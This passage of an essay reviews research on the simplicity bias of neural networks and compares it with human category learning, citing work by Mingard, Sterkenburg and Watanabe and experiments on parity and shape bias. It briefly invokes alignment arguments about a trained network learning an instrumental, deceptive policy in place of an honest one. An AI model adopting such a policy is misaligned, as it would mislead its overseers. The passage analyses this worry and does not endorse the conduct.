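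Mingard's complexity measure is the length of the shortest such OR-of-ANDs formula. This is close to the measure Feldman used for people, except that Feldman's formulas could nest. For the six types of category that contain four of eight objects, these lengths are 1, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 12, which puts the types in the same order as the corrected lengths on Feldman's measure.

Mingard trained the network on rules with seven features, showing it up to 96 of the 128 possible objects and testing it on the rest. It generalised well when the rule had a short formula and badly when it had a long one. Weight decay, a penalty on non-zero weights, strengthened the preference for short formulas and let the network learn some rules perfectly, including the odd-or-even rule for four of the seven features. The shortest formula for that rule has eight ANDs of four features each, and the network's weights encoded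 exactly that formula. Without weight decay, the network never did better than chance on odd-or-even rules for six or seven features, and for seven features more examples made it worse.

This does not show that networks share the human measure. Mingard built this network out of ANDs and an OR, so short formulas of that kind were likely to be easy for it. Odd-or-even rules were also rarer among random networks than other rules with formulas of the same length, so length was not the only influence. And because the output unit can just as easily give the opposite answer, a category and its complement are equally simple for the network, though Feldman's participants did not find them equally easy.

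The training method was also unusual. Weights limited to three values have no gradient, so Mingard did not use gradient descent. The main method was a random search, which proposes changes to the weights and accepts or rejects them according to their effect on the error. A greedy search that tried all single changes and kept one of the best gave similar results.

There is a little evidence that ordinary networks also lean towards ORs of ANDs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units that learned a rule written as an AND of eight ORs. The trained weights seemed to represent the same rule as an OR of ANDs. This is one example, and it concerns how a network stores a rule it has been taught, not which rule it learns when several fit the data.

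### Does the training method matter?

All of these results could have a simpler explanation, which is that simple functions already fill most of the weight space. Any method of fitting the data would then probably find a simple function, and gradient descent need not add any bias toward simplicity. The previous section's account of the tanh networks made a similar assumption.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the idea by comparing two probabilities for the same function. The first is the probability that SGD training produces the function. The second is the probability that a network with random weights computes it, given that the network fits the training set. For a fixed training set, the second depends only on the random-weight prior, because conditioning on the fit multiplies the prior probability of every function that fits by the same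 factor.

They defined a function by the answers it gives on a small test set, then trained between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment and counted how often each set of answers came up. They could not find networks that fit the training data by drawing them at random, so they estimated the second probability with an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. The two probabilities agreed well across several architectures, data sets and variants of SGD.

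In one experiment, the networks learned to sort handwritten digits into two groups from 10,000 examples and were tested on 100 pictures. About half of the trained networks and about half of the random ones gave the same set of answers, which included one mistake. The probability of a random network giving a particular set of answers varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude from one set to another, so this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture mainly causes the bias and that SGD makes smaller adjustments to it.

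Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their simplest method, guess and check, repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a network fits the training set. These networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by gradient descent. Other search methods that ignore gradients also gave good results.

Guess and check avoids the infinite-width approximation, and it shows that gradient descent is not necessary for generalisation. But it works only with very small training sets, because the chance that a random network fits the data falls quickly as examples are added. So it can't show whether gradient descent contributes more when a network learns from millions of examples.

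Mingard later qualified his view, writing in his thesis that whether SGD behaves like random sampling "depends on the neural network". He describes a network with two convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Trained networks and random networks that fit the training data had similar overall error rates but made different mistakes. The random networks misclassified two of the pictures about 75% of the time, while the trained ones did so only about 5% of the time. Mingard attributes the difference to training having changed the features the network uses, which the random-weight prior does not capture.

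He found a different kind of gap in five-layer tanh networks with very large starting weights. On handwritten digits, random networks that fit the training data were wrong 41% of the time on average, while trained networks were wrong about 10% of the time. Yet a majority vote among the random networks would have been about as accurate as a single trained network. The random networks all share a pattern, but each adds its own noise. Training finds the shared pattern and discards most of the noise because gradient descent makes large changes in the directions where the data give a strong signal and small changes elsewhere.

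The evidence suggests that how much the prior and training each contribute depends on the network. In wide, shallow networks on easy tasks, the prior explains most of what training finds. Training contributes more when a network has to develop new features. That is surely the more relevant case for large modern systems, although nobody has made these comparisons on them. The CIFAR-10 result also shows that equal test scores are weak evidence that two methods tend to learn the same rules, because different rules can produce the same number of errors. The difference would show up when the inputs change.

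### A preference without a proof

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that even if trained networks favour simple functions, there is no proof that this is why they generalise. They contrast this use of Occam's razor with an older appeal to simplicity that did have a proof.

The older proof concerns classes of rules that are fixed before the learner sees any data. Suppose a class contains 1,000 rules. A rule that is wrong about more than 10% of inputs has less than a 0.003% chance of fitting 100 random examples, since 0.9^100 is about 0.00003. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 rules is that inaccurate and still fits is therefore below 3%, so a rule in the class that fits the examples is probably accurate.

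The guarantee holds because the list is short, no matter how complicated each of the 1,000 rules is. Statistical learning theory extends the idea to infinite classes by replacing the number of rules with the capacity of the class, which measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. A class has this kind of guarantee for every possible source of data if and only if its capacity is finite, and lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Counting a class's adjustable numbers is not a reliable way to measure its capacity, since the family of waves sin(αx) has infinite capacity with only one adjustable number, α.

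This theory is not useful for large networks. Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones, and ordinary networks still learned to fit them almost perfectly, so the class of functions that gradient descent can reach is not small. Yet the same networks generalise well when trained on the true labels, and did only slightly worse without the usual explicit penalties.

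Many researchers explain this by saying that training picks a simple function from the huge number that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues count the work on inbuilt simplicity by Mingard, Rees and colleagues among these explanations. They object that the simplicity now belongs to an individual function, and they know of no comparable theorem connecting that kind of simplicity to generalisation. Low norm, smoothness and short description length all depend on a choice of units, parameters or language. In the earlier two-weight model, changing the units changed which solution had the smallest norm.

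A specialist might reply that a theorem about individual rules does exist. If one fixes a code for rules in advance, then with 95% confidence every rule that has a code of K bits and fits m random examples has an error rate of at most

(0.69 × K + 3) / m.

A 20-bit rule that fits 1,000 examples is thus wrong at most about 1.7% of the time. But the theorem holds for every code, including absurd ones. It works because few rules can have short codes, so it is another argument that relies on the list of candidate rules being short. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about bounds of this kind, which give useful guarantees only when the rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. The theorem gives no reason to expect that.

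The missing reason has to come from something about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three options but endorse none of them. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which they find too sweeping. Using the success of machine learning as evidence for this assumption would also make the explanation circular. The second is that people help make data simple by the way they collect and classify it. The third is to justify the assumption of simplicity separately for each domain.

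Their paper is a preliminary version, and the criticism seems right, but it does not cast doubt on the experiments, which show that stronger or weaker biases towards simplicity change how well networks generalise on particular tasks. It does rule out treating those results as instances of a general law. The gap also matters for alignment in a way that a better theorem might not fix. Both the classical guarantee and the bound on short codes assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so neither would apply to the husky on grass.

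## Do networks prefer short programs?

Many alignment arguments assume that trained networks prefer short programs. Christiano counted bits to compare the honest policy with the instrumental one, and the worry about agents inside the universal prior starts from the 2^(−length) rule. In the experiments on random networks, the functions that random weights compute most often also compress well. This is weaker support for the assumption than it seems, because a function can have a short program and still compress badly. For example, the binary digits of pi have a Lempel-Ziv score close to that of random digits, although a few lines of code can print any number of them.

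### Room near a solution

Singular learning theory gives a more exact account of what might count as simple for a network. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview with a leading researcher in the field, describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep networks. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe proved its main theorems, which concern an idealised learner that starts with a prior over all weight settings and updates it by Bayes' rule instead of following gradients.

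The theory measures a solution's complexity by its learning coefficient, λ. The volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than a small amount ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. Dividing ε by 100 divides this volume by about 10 when λ is 1/2, but by about 10^20 when λ is 10. A low λ therefore means that a relatively large volume of the weight space around the solution has nearly as low a loss.

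In the two-weight model, every pair with w1 + 2w2 = 5 fits the example. The pairs with a loss below ε form a strip around that line, and the strip's width is proportional to the square root of ε. So λ is 1/2, even though the model has two weights, because moving along the line doesn't change the loss. In a model where every weight matters separately, each one adds 1/2 to λ. A neural network's λ can be far below half its number of weights, and it depends on the data as well as the architecture.

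With n training examples, the learner can barely distinguish settings whose average losses differ by less than about 1/n. The weight it gives to a solution with average loss L is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a score,

nL + λ log n,

and the learner favours the solution with the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 10.

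| Examples | Score of the simple solution | Score of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 13.8 = 113.8 | 90 + 69.1 = 159.1 |
| 7,100 | 710 + 17.7 = 727.7 | 639 + 88.7 = 727.7 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 + 23.0 = 10,023.0 | 9,000 + 115.1 = 9,115.1 |

At 1,000 examples the simple solution is more probable, despite being less accurate. The scores are logarithms, so a gap of 45 means odds of more than 10^19 to 1. The two solutions are equally probable near 7,100 examples, and by 100,000 the complex one is far more probable. Marty and colleagues predicted a similar switch from colour to shape, but their formula penalises a complex rule by a fixed number of bits. Here the penalty grows with the data, though much more slowly than the reward for accuracy.

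### Dead code

The usual argument that a function with a short program has more room around it relies on dead code, meaning code that never affects the output. Suppose a learner's adjustable part is a tape of 1,000 bits, which a computer reads from the start until it meets an instruction to stop. If a program takes up 100 bits, the other 900 can hold anything, so 2^900 of the 2^1000 possible tapes run that program. That is a share of 2^−100, compared with 2^−200 for a program of 200 bits. If the tape is filled by coin flips, the shorter program is 2^100 times as likely as the longer one, just as it is under the 2^(−length) prior, even though nobody built a preference for short programs into the machine.

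Networks also have something like dead code. If all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. Suppose a unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the network can compute its function without this unit, the unit adds at most 1/2 to λ, because only the outgoing weight has to stay near zero. If the function requires the unit, the unit can add up to 11/2. A function that leaves many units idle therefore takes up much more of parameter space than one that requires them all.

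Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite a proof of this effect by Buzaglo and colleagues. It shows that in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up disproportionately large regions of weight space. But Ebtekar and colleagues note that a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program. They consider it an open question whether the preference extends to all short programs, and what it implies for practical training methods.

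A program can loop, so it can repeat one instruction a million times with only a few extra bits of code. An ordinary feed-forward network sends its input through a fixed series of layers, so, like an electronic circuit, it needs separate machinery for each step. The dead-code argument gives a good reason to expect networks to prefer small circuits, but some functions with very short programs need large circuits.

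### When the longer program wins

The learning coefficient also favors resistance to error, which program length does not measure. Suppose the computer with the tape sometimes misreads a bit of its program. The adjustable quantities are now the chances of misreading each bit, and a solution is a program that the computer reads perfectly. Its λ depends on how quickly the answers get worse as misreadings become more likely.

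A bit of dead code adds nothing to the program's complexity, because misreading it changes nothing. Any other bit adds at most 1/2. If the program still gives the right answer after up to s misreadings of a particular bit, that bit adds at most 1/(s + 2), which is 1/3 when s = 1.

Suppose a program has 90 bits, each costing the full 1/2, so that λ is 45. A second version runs the same calculation three times and takes a majority vote, which lets it survive one misreading of any of the 90 bits. If the instructions for the vote take 20 more bits at the full price, and the costs simply add up, then λ is at most

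90/3 + 20/2 = 40.

The second program is longer and slower but has a lower learning coefficient. With 1,000 examples and equal accuracy, the learner would favour it by at least 1,000^5 (10^15) to 1.

Nobody knows whether the training of real networks shares this preference. Transformers sometimes contain "backup heads", which take over a job when researchers disable the component that normally does it. These suggest that it might, but they could have other causes. Still, the example is enough to show that this kind of simplicity is not the same as brevity, so predicting what a network will learn by counting bits may measure the wrong thing.

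### Small weights and short programs

A more literal connection to program length comes from weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a theorem about networks that store each weight with a fixed number of digits. The theorem is easiest to state if the only allowed weights are −1, 0 and 1, because the penalty then just counts the non-zero weights. If a function's shortest program has K bits, the smallest number N of non-zero weights that a network needs to compute it is approximately

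N ≈ K / log2 K,

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. A program of a million bits would correspond to about 50,000 non-zero weights.

The proof converts between networks and programs in both directions. To turn a network into a program, it lists the network's N non-zero weights. Recording each weight's position takes about log2 N bits, so the whole list takes roughly N log2 N bits. To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's bits in the positions of the non-zero weights. There are about 2.8 × 10^53 ways to place ten non-zero weights in a grid of a million positions, which is enough to store 177 bits. The rest of the network decodes the program from these positions and runs it.

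The theorem requires a network that applies the same layer repeatedly and has memory that grows without limit. Standard networks have neither feature within a single pass. The theorem also describes the best possible weights, but does not show that gradient descent finds them. The paper is a preprint, and Musat used AI tools extensively to construct the proofs.

Even if training did find the smallest weights, the theorem would not settle the arguments that depend on it most. It concerns ratios, and the difference between two numbers can be large even when their ratio is close to 1. In Christiano's made-up numbers, the honest and instrumental systems differ by 9,000 bits out of about a trillion. The theorem allows the honest system to have the longer program and still need fewer non-zero weights.

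Musat also studied these looped networks with random weights. If each weight is an independent draw from the same distribution, then as the networks grow, either almost none of them have small weight norms or almost all of them never output anything. The theorem about the smallest weights therefore doesn't carry over to the random-weight prior. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a bias towards simple functions in ordinary networks without loops, and Musat leaves open whether drawing the weights some other way would produce one in looped networks.

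### Programs found inside networks

Researchers can also look inside a trained network for a program. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), an essay on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, collects results from such work. It proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts.

One of its two main examples is grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Power and colleagues discovered this in small networks trained on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues then studied it in a small transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised the training answers but did no better than chance on the other pairs. Much later, when its training loss was already close to the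 minimum, its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. To score a possible answer c for the sum of a and b, it calculates

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for several whole numbers k and adds the results. For 100 + 50, the correct remainder is 37. With c = 37 the fraction makes a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1. For other values of c the cosines point in different directions and largely cancel.

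Memorising 30% of the answers takes about 26,000 bits, whereas the circular method has a short description and works for every pair. Both fit the training data, so fit alone can't explain why the network switched from memorising to the circular method. Weight decay is a plausible cause, since Musat notes that it can produce this kind of late generalisation by itself.

The network's program is still odd by human standards. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum exceeded 112. The two programs give the same answers, so they express the same hypothesis, but they could make different variations easy. For example, capping the sum at 112 instead of subtracting 113 is a small change to the human program, but it has no obvious counterpart in a method based on rotations around a circle.

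The essay's other main example is InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Olah and colleagues traced its car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn combine detectors for simpler shapes and edges. The network uses the same edge detectors for faces and buildings. People also seem to build hypotheses from reusable parts.

The essay acknowledges that such clear results are rare, and compares the messier networks to a chip that runs video games. Neuroscientists who probed the chip one transistor at a time would not find the program it runs. That is a fair warning against giving up too early, but it also means that an illegible network can't count as evidence against the hypothesis. The essay also defines a program broadly, as any solution that combines simple pieces that each take few inputs. This definition covers large circuits as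 well as small ones, so a network could consist entirely of such pieces without preferring the shortest arrangement of them.

### A short program that transformers find hard

The odd-or-even rule, or parity, is a good test because its program is short. The program starts with "even", switches between "even" and "odd" at every 1, and reports the last value. The same few instructions work for a string of ten digits or ten thousand. If transformers preferred short programs in general, they should learn parity easily.

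Transformers have difficulty learning parity over a whole string (whether it contains an odd number of 1s). Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers are biased towards functions with low sensitivity, meaning that changing one digit of the input seldom changes the answer. Parity is as sensitive as a function can be, since changing any digit reverses the answer. If a rule depended on only a few digits, the transformers learned it very well, even when some training labels were wrong.

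Attention helps explain the difficulty. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages. If it averages evenly over 1,000 digits, changing one digit moves the average by only 0.001, and the later layers must turn that small change into the opposite answer. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that transformers whose output depends on many parts of the input occupy isolated points in weight space. Parity has a very short program, but very few of the weight settings around a solution also compute it, so the link suggested by the dead-code argument fails here.

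The difficulty largely goes away if the transformer can write down intermediate results. It can then record "even" or "odd" after each digit, and each new entry depends only on the last entry and the next digit. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that such step-by-step reasoning brings transformers closer to universal computers. What counts as simple for a model therefore depends on whether it answers at once or reasons first. Similarly, people can't see at a glance whether a long string has an odd number of 1s, but they can easily find out by going through it with a finger.

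### Does the learning coefficient explain generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why networks generalise. The share of weight settings that produce roughly a given function depends on how the model turns weights into functions, and a designer could give a large share to functions that nobody would call simple. As an example, Skalse describes an artificial model with 15 weights that produces polynomials up to the fourth degree. He argues that it meets all the theory's assumptions but would still generalise badly.

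One reader disputed the details of the example, but researchers who work on the theory accepted the general point. One of them replied that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than it seems to need can generalise at all, but he agreed that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data.

The theory narrows that question to why networks trained on natural data end up with a low λ. If the model can represent the true source of the data, a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss is about λ/n once the number of examples, n, is large. With 1,000 examples, a λ of 2 gives an excess of about 0.002 and a λ of 10 gives about 0.01. Why λ ends up low depends on the facts about architecture that Skalse wants to study.

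The condition "once n is large" is also a serious one. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that, for networks with many weights and limited data, the approximation's errors could grow exponentially with something like the number of weights. Supporters reply that the formula has worked surprisingly well in experiments with small models and modest amounts of data, but they don't claim to know whether it holds for large language models. Some still hope to use the theory to predict how attempts to teach AI systems human values might fail.

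Skalse also thinks that explaining generalisation requires showing whether and how a network's inductive bias aligns with human priors. He believes that computational complexity largely captures those priors in most contexts, and he expects ordinary fully connected networks to favour functions with small circuits, or something very close to that.

This seems too strong as a condition for explaining test scores. A network predicts well if its bias suits the source of the data, whether or not people share that bias. Human priors become essential when the data fit more than one answer but people still think one is right, as with the husky on grass.

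The claim about people is also only partly true. A circuit can compute the parity of three features with just two exclusive-or gates, yet people found this the hardest of the six types of category. The children who blamed food for a tummy ache were not choosing the less complex explanation either. So even if networks were proven to prefer small circuits, they would still not match much of the human prior.

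### Simple for whom?

Every predictor has a simplicity bias under some code, so Sterkenburg thinks that calling a predictor biased toward simplicity tells us little by itself. He makes the same point about the popular idea that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction. For any working prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on its running time so that the method counts as an approximation. Saying that a network approximates Solomonoff induction therefore does not distinguish it from a method that predicts badly.

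An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why no real learner can favour every short program. For any learner that a computer can run, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one the learner gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The learner never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, however long it trains. But a fairly short program generates the sequence: the learner's code plus an instruction to choose the less likely bit. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no computer can run it.

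Sterkenburg finds the match that Mingard, Rees and colleagues found between random networks and a compression score interesting and possibly significant, but he objects to treating that score as a stand-in for a universal measure. He sees finding the bias as a starting point for asking which kinds of data it suits. That question is useful in the case of parity, where "transformers prefer functions with low sensitivity" predicts the result correctly but "networks prefer short programs" does not.

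Ebtekar and colleagues defend the universal approach but concede that "simplicity" has become a catch-all for any preference. They propose to measure a program's length relative to the information a learner already has. Someone who owns no books might need the full text of *Hamlet*, while "Text of *Hamlet*" is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. They prove that another predictor can beat an ideal learner of this kind by more than a fixed number of bits only if the predictor's code contains information about the data that the learner lacked. They also argue that the best current AI systems roughly approximate such a learner, though they call the evidence preliminary.

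This proposal replaces the question of which language is right with the question of what the learner already knows, which is easier to investigate. A pretrained network's background knowledge includes whatever its weights already contain. This fits the earlier point that the simplicity of an honest policy depends on how much it adds to what the network already has. A person's background is different and includes years of seeing dogs in gardens and living rooms. The person and the network could both prefer programs that are short given what they already know and still disagree about the husky, because a rule that one can state in a few bits might take the other thousands.

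## How do people and networks compare on the same task?

Psychologists and machine learning researchers have mostly studied simplicity with different tasks, so when their results disagree, the tasks may be the reason. Agreement is also hard to interpret when the tasks differ. Feldman's participants and Mingard's toy network both did worse on rules with longer formulas, but the participants memorised categories they had seen in full, while the network had to classify objects it had never seen. A few research groups have avoided this problem by giving people and networks the same task.

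### Which shape produced the dots?

Suppose ten red dots appear on a screen between a single black point and a short black line. The dots are scattered randomly around a true centre, which is either the point or somewhere on the line. If the dots are centred exactly halfway between the two shapes, the point is the better guess. Most positions on the line are further from the dots than the nearest one, so the dots are less probable, on average, under the line than under the point. This is the Bayesian penalty on flexible families. If the line is one unit long and one unit from the point, and the dots scatter with a standard deviation of one unit, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 for the point.

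*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this task to measure how strongly people penalise the more flexible of two explanations. It tested each of the four parts of the Bayesian penalty with a separate version of the task.

| Penalty | Favoured shape | Penalised shape | Strength when people looked for the source | Strength when people looked for the nearest shape |
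|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | a point | a line | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | a line lying side-on to the dots | a line of the same length with its end towards the dots | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | a short line | a line three times as long | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | a curve that bends around the dots | a curve that bends away from them | 2.21 | 2.27 |

A strength of 1 means people applied the penalty exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, given how much weight they put on distance, and 0 means they ignored the penalty.

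In the first experiment, 202 people each did 500 trials of one version of the task. They had to imagine that the dots were seeds from a flower in one of two flower beds, and say which bed the flower was in. They saw their score only after every 100 trials, and perfect use of the penalties would have gained them about five more correct answers in 500. They therefore had little opportunity to learn the penalties during the task, and probably already had them when they started.

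People applied all four penalties, but in the wrong proportions. When the dots are halfway between a short line and one three times as long, Bayes' rule favours the short line by about 2.7 to 1. An ideal observer would penalise a line more for its extra length than for being a line rather than a point. Participants did the opposite. Piasini and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to penalties that are easy to work out, since anyone can tell a point from a line, while volume involves the whole shape. But in their reply to a reviewer, they note that volume in this task is just the line's length, which makes the suggestion less convincing.

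In the second experiment, 201 new participants judged which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. Flexibility is irrelevant to that question, so any penalty for it causes mistakes. Participants applied the penalties anyway. Three of the penalties were almost as strong as before, while the dimensionality penalty fell by about half, although both estimates of it are rough.

Piasini and colleagues also trained 50 networks on each question. Networks trained to find the source of the dots applied the penalties at close to the ideal strengths, while those trained to find the nearest shape hardly applied them. Unlike the networks, people kept their preference for simplicity on the nearest-shape question, where it hurt their performance.

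However, each network trained on 250,000 trials with the correct answers, whereas people had a short practice session and then no feedback on individual trials. The experiment therefore compares the preference people arrived with to the one networks had after training. It shows that training can remove this preference from a network, but people might also lose it after as much training. The penalties also concern the flexibility of the explanations on the screen, not the complexity of the function the network computes, so the results are compatible with the evidence that networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions.

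eLife's assessment of the study calls the evidence convincing, but the journal's reviewers had reservations. One found the paper very hard to understand and could not see how the boundary and robustness penalties related to simplicity. This reviewer also asked whether sensitivity to a penalty means that people prefer simpler shapes. Piasini and colleagues replied that it does if "prefer" means choosing the simpler shape when both fit equally well, which seems a reasonable definition. A more serious problem is that the experiments used only four pairs of shapes. The boundary and robustness penalties vary with the position of the dots, so participants at least met a range of values. The results for dimensionality and volume each depend on a single pair.

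### Simple rules first, exceptions later

The three-feature categories that psychologists have used since the 1960s also work well for networks, because a network can take the features as inputs. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught 87 people to sort pictures of bees that differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs. Participants went through all eight bees 48 times, with feedback after each answer. A rule based on one feature did better than chance in every category but got some bees wrong. The researchers also trained a network with 20 hidden units on the same categories, repeating the training 1,000 times.

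People and networks both learned the bees that fitted a one-feature rule faster than the bees that didn't. The researchers also estimated which rule each participant was using on each trial and calculated the rule's sensitivity, or how often changing one feature changes the answer. Sensitivity rose during learning in both groups. People therefore share the early preference for low-sensitivity rules that Bhattamishra and colleagues had found in transformers.

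Participants then sorted bees with one feature hidden and got no feedback. Some of these bees had no right answer. If the rule is "at most one feature", a bee with one visible feature and one hidden feature could belong to either group. People who had relied more on a particular feature while learning also relied more on it in this test, even though they had since mastered the full rule. This is some of the most relevant evidence for the safety argument because it concerns what a learner does when its training does not determine the answer. But it comes from only 20 people, and the researchers did not give the networks the same test.

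In a larger experiment, reported in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 207 people a type V category, in which one feature gives the right answer for six of eight cartoon bugs and the other two bugs are exceptions. For each participant, they trained a separate network on the same sequence of 240 trials.

When the bugs came in mixed order, people got 44% of the exceptions right in the first block of 48 trials. That is worse than guessing, as it would be if they applied the one-feature rule to every bug. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell to 44%, at around the 70th trial. By the third block, 48% of people were following the one-feature rule and 25% had also learned the exceptions.

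The order of the examples strongly affected how many learners had mastered both the rule and its exceptions by the final test.

| Order of examples | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, exceptions added gradually | 65% | 51% |
| Mixed throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Many exceptions at first, then gradually fewer | 19% | 29% |

Starting with the rule also made people more accurate on the bugs that obeyed it, but it made networks slightly less accurate on those bugs. This difference may have little to do with simplicity. When the researchers added a final block with the usual mixture of bugs, the networks no longer did worse on the bugs that obeyed the rule, and they kept their advantage on the exceptions. Apparently the most recent examples had just influenced the networks too much.

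Some of the resemblance arises because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match people's average accuracy. However, starting with the rule helped networks learn the exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that the researchers tried, so this result does not depend on matching the networks to people.

The second experiment was a stricter test because it reused the learning rate and noise level from the first. Before learning the type V category, 1,027 people learned a different one, based either on a single feature or on the exclusive-or of two features. Earlier training on the simpler, one-feature category made both people and networks depend more on seeing examples in a helpful order. Starting with the rule raised the share of people who had learned the exceptions by the last block from 42% to 79%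 after one-feature training, but only from 51% to 73% after exclusive-or training. In the networks, it raised accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after one-feature training and 1.8 points after exclusive-or training.

The researchers looked for the cause inside the networks. After one-feature training, the hidden units responded to little more than one dimension of the bugs, compared with about three after exclusive-or training. When the researchers froze the hidden layer so that earlier training couldn't change it, the type of earlier training no longer mattered. They couldn't examine people's mental representations this way, so they relied on reaction times as an indirect measure.

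*Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) compares children with networks. It argues that two learners can reach similar average scores for different reasons, so the most informative question is whether the same changes to a task affect both in the same way. By that standard, the bug experiments are good evidence of a real similarity between people and networks, at least for small networks and categories with three features.

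### Guessing the common answer

Before a learner picks up even a one-feature rule, it may learn which answers are common. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues studied this stage in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024). Their task involved eight planets with three plants each, and some plants belonged to several planets. Ten people practised for about an hour a day over three days.

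The simplest strategy is to ignore the planet and answer according to how common each plant is. If half the planets have a certain fern, giving the fern a value of one half every time produces the smallest squared error of any constant answer. A learner using this strategy picks the common plants too often, including for planets that don't have them. People and several kinds of network made this mistake early in training. A second group of 46 people recruited online showed the same pattern more slowly.

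The researchers traced the effect in networks to bias terms and to overlap between inputs. Many networks have bias terms, adjustable numbers that a layer adds whatever the input is. Every training example can adjust a bias term, so the network quickly learns whatever its examples have in common. The researchers proved that linear networks with bias terms learn the constant answer first in tasks of this kind, and those without bias terms did not show the effect. Image networks without bias terms still showed it when handwritten digits replaced the planets, because pictures of different digits overlap a good deal. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved each kind of digit to its own part of a larger image.

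Rubruck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these explanations, if either, applies to people. Another, more ordinary explanation is that participants were trying to earn bonus points. They got one for each plant they identified correctly at the first attempt, so anyone who didn't yet know a planet had good reason to choose the common plants. A network trained by gradient descent doesn't reason about bonuses, so people and networks may have made the same mistake for different reasons.

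### Shape or texture?

In these experiments, feedback eventually revealed the right answer for every object. Photographs are more like the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles, because an object's shape and texture nearly always indicate the same label.

In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested which one networks rely on by making the two disagree. They used a program that transfers the style of one picture to another to produce images such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, or a bear with the texture of a clock. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

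shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

When an image's shape and texture suggest different objects, people follow shape about 95% of the time, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, follows texture 77% of the time, a shape bias of about 23%.

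One way to reduce a network's preference for texture is to retrain it on stylised images, in which each object keeps its shape but takes its texture from an unrelated picture, so texture no longer predicts the label. This raises the network's shape bias without changing its architecture, so the preference for texture must depend at least partly on the training data. But *Visual Anagrams* shows that shape-bias scores are hard to interpret. Removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test images raised ordinary networks' scores by as much as retraining did. A network can therefore score higher because texture influences it less, even if it is no better at recognising shapes.

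Kim and colleagues found further problems with the test. The score is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. Many of the images are hard to recognise. When networks could choose from all the labels they had learned, they identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. In a study with 88 people, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The 95% figure for people may therefore partly reflect how hard the textures are to identify.

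Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 images in 20 categories, half of them easiest to recognise by shape and half by texture. A network's score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all labels. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral. The original test probably exaggerated the gap between networks and people, but the new result does not show that there is no gap. The new test measures how well a network recognises each cue separately, and a network could recognise both equally well and still follow texture when they conflict. Kim and colleagues used human participants to check that the images were clear, but did not measure people's preference for shape or texture.

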